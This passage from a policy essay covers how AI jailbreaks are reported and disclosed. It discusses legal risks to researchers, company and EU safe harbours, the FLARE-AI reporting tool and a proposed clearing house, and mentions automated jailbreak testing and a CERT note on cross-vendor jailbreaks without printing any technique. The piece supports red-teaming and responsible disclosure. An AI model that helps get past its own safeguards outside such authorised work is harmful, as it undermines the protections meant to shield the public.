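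A developer that receives a report could pass it on to other developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but the public can't see how much they use it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Researchers therefore have to report to each developer separately, filling in a different form each time. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

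Governments are even less likely to hear about a jailbreak. In June, the Executive Office of the President ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearing house, but the clearing house is meant to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. State incident reports generally cover harm that has already happened. Officials therefore depend on developers choosing to tell them, or on a well-connected informant such as Amazon.

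### The legal risks of an automated attack

Anyone who reports a jailbreak admits to having attacked the model. Looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, so the most likely penalty is a closed account. The Federation of American Scientists warned in 2024 that leading companies' terms prohibited safety research and exposed researchers to bans or even lawsuits. In March of that year, more than 350 researchers and advocates had called for a safe harbour. A study described by Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers.

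Researchers who automate jailbreak attempts are more likely to have their accounts banned. AISI ran its attack program on accounts that were exempt from bans. A researcher without that exemption would have to keep opening new accounts, which looks much more like fraud than research.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer misuse, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Someone who sends prompts through their own account has permission to use the service, so prosecution seems unlikely. The risk is probably higher for someone who returns under a false name after a ban.

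In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, isn't obviously security research. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher.

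Copyright law adds a third risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A classifier that blocks weapons advice doesn't seem to protect a copyrighted work, so a claim over an ordinary jailbreak looks weak. But the law is uncertain enough that researchers and a chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee have asked for an explicit exemption.

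### Safe harbours from companies

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Anthropic includes one in its public bug bounty, but relying on it for an automated jailbreak test would be risky. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, its rules forbid tools that generate substantial traffic, and Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

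HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for many companies, offers a standard safe harbour for AI research that explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A company that adopts it promises to take no legal action, to relax restrictive terms of service to a limited extent, and to support researchers if others bring claims over authorised work. HackerOne also says that a company shouldn't decide by itself what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively.

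Adopting this safe harbour is voluntary and doesn't widen the scope of a company's bounty, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still refuse jailbreak reports. A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor. But for most researchers the practical danger comes from the company itself, so even a private promise would remove much of the risk.

### Protection under the EU code

European rules go further for some researchers. In Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The company may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. A technical retaliation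 might be closing an account. The protection has five conditions:

1. The evaluators don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
2. They don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and they minimise, protect and delete any they do access.
3. They don't deliberately use the access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They don't use their findings to threaten anyone. Publishing under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat.
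5. They follow the company's public disclosure procedure.

The first condition is less restrictive of automated testing than Anthropic's safe harbour, because heavy traffic violates it only if the evaluator intends to disrupt the service.

Under the fifth condition, the company's procedure also may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase systemic risk. Full instructions for a universal biology jailbreak that still works would surely qualify, but a statement that the jailbreak exists, with its success rate, usually wouldn't.

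The measure protects only "independent external evaluators", whom companies select using criteria they publish. A hobbyist who finds a jailbreak uninvited may not qualify, and it is unclear whether bounty participants do. If they do, an agreement that keeps jailbreaks secret indefinitely, even after they are fixed, is hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance, but that wouldn't help people who test Meta's models, because Meta hasn't signed the Code.

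### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreaks year-round. It would check submitters' identities, grade each finding against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would then have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish an account of the work. Developers would jointly fund the rewards, and the clearing house would publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

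The model for a reporting channel is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws between companies since 1988. It has already handled jailbreaks. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked, with almost the same wording, on services from several leading developers. The centre began notifying companies on 6 March 2025 and published the note on 25 April.

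No company could suppress the finding, which is the main advantage of using an intermediary. But six of the seven companies listed as notified had given no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The centre reported that various vendors had changed their services, but it had no power to make the others respond. It also rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so the case doesn't show how well the process would work for a biological jailbreak too dangerous to describe.

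Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets a researcher fill in one form with six required fields and send it to the recipients they choose, including developers, incident databases and the CERT Coordination Center. Specialists at the center review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The tool could replace several separate forms for reporting the four-model jailbreak.

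The flaw-reporting system was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports from it. The system doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the AI Office.

Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally. A clearing house that reproduces and grades jailbreaks would have more difficulty avoiding it, and would need secure facilities and vetted staff to handle jailbreaks involving biological weapons. It could start with cyber jailbreaks, for which Anthropic already lets researchers share findings with other companies and a draft severity scale exists. It could add biology after showing that it can keep reports confidential.
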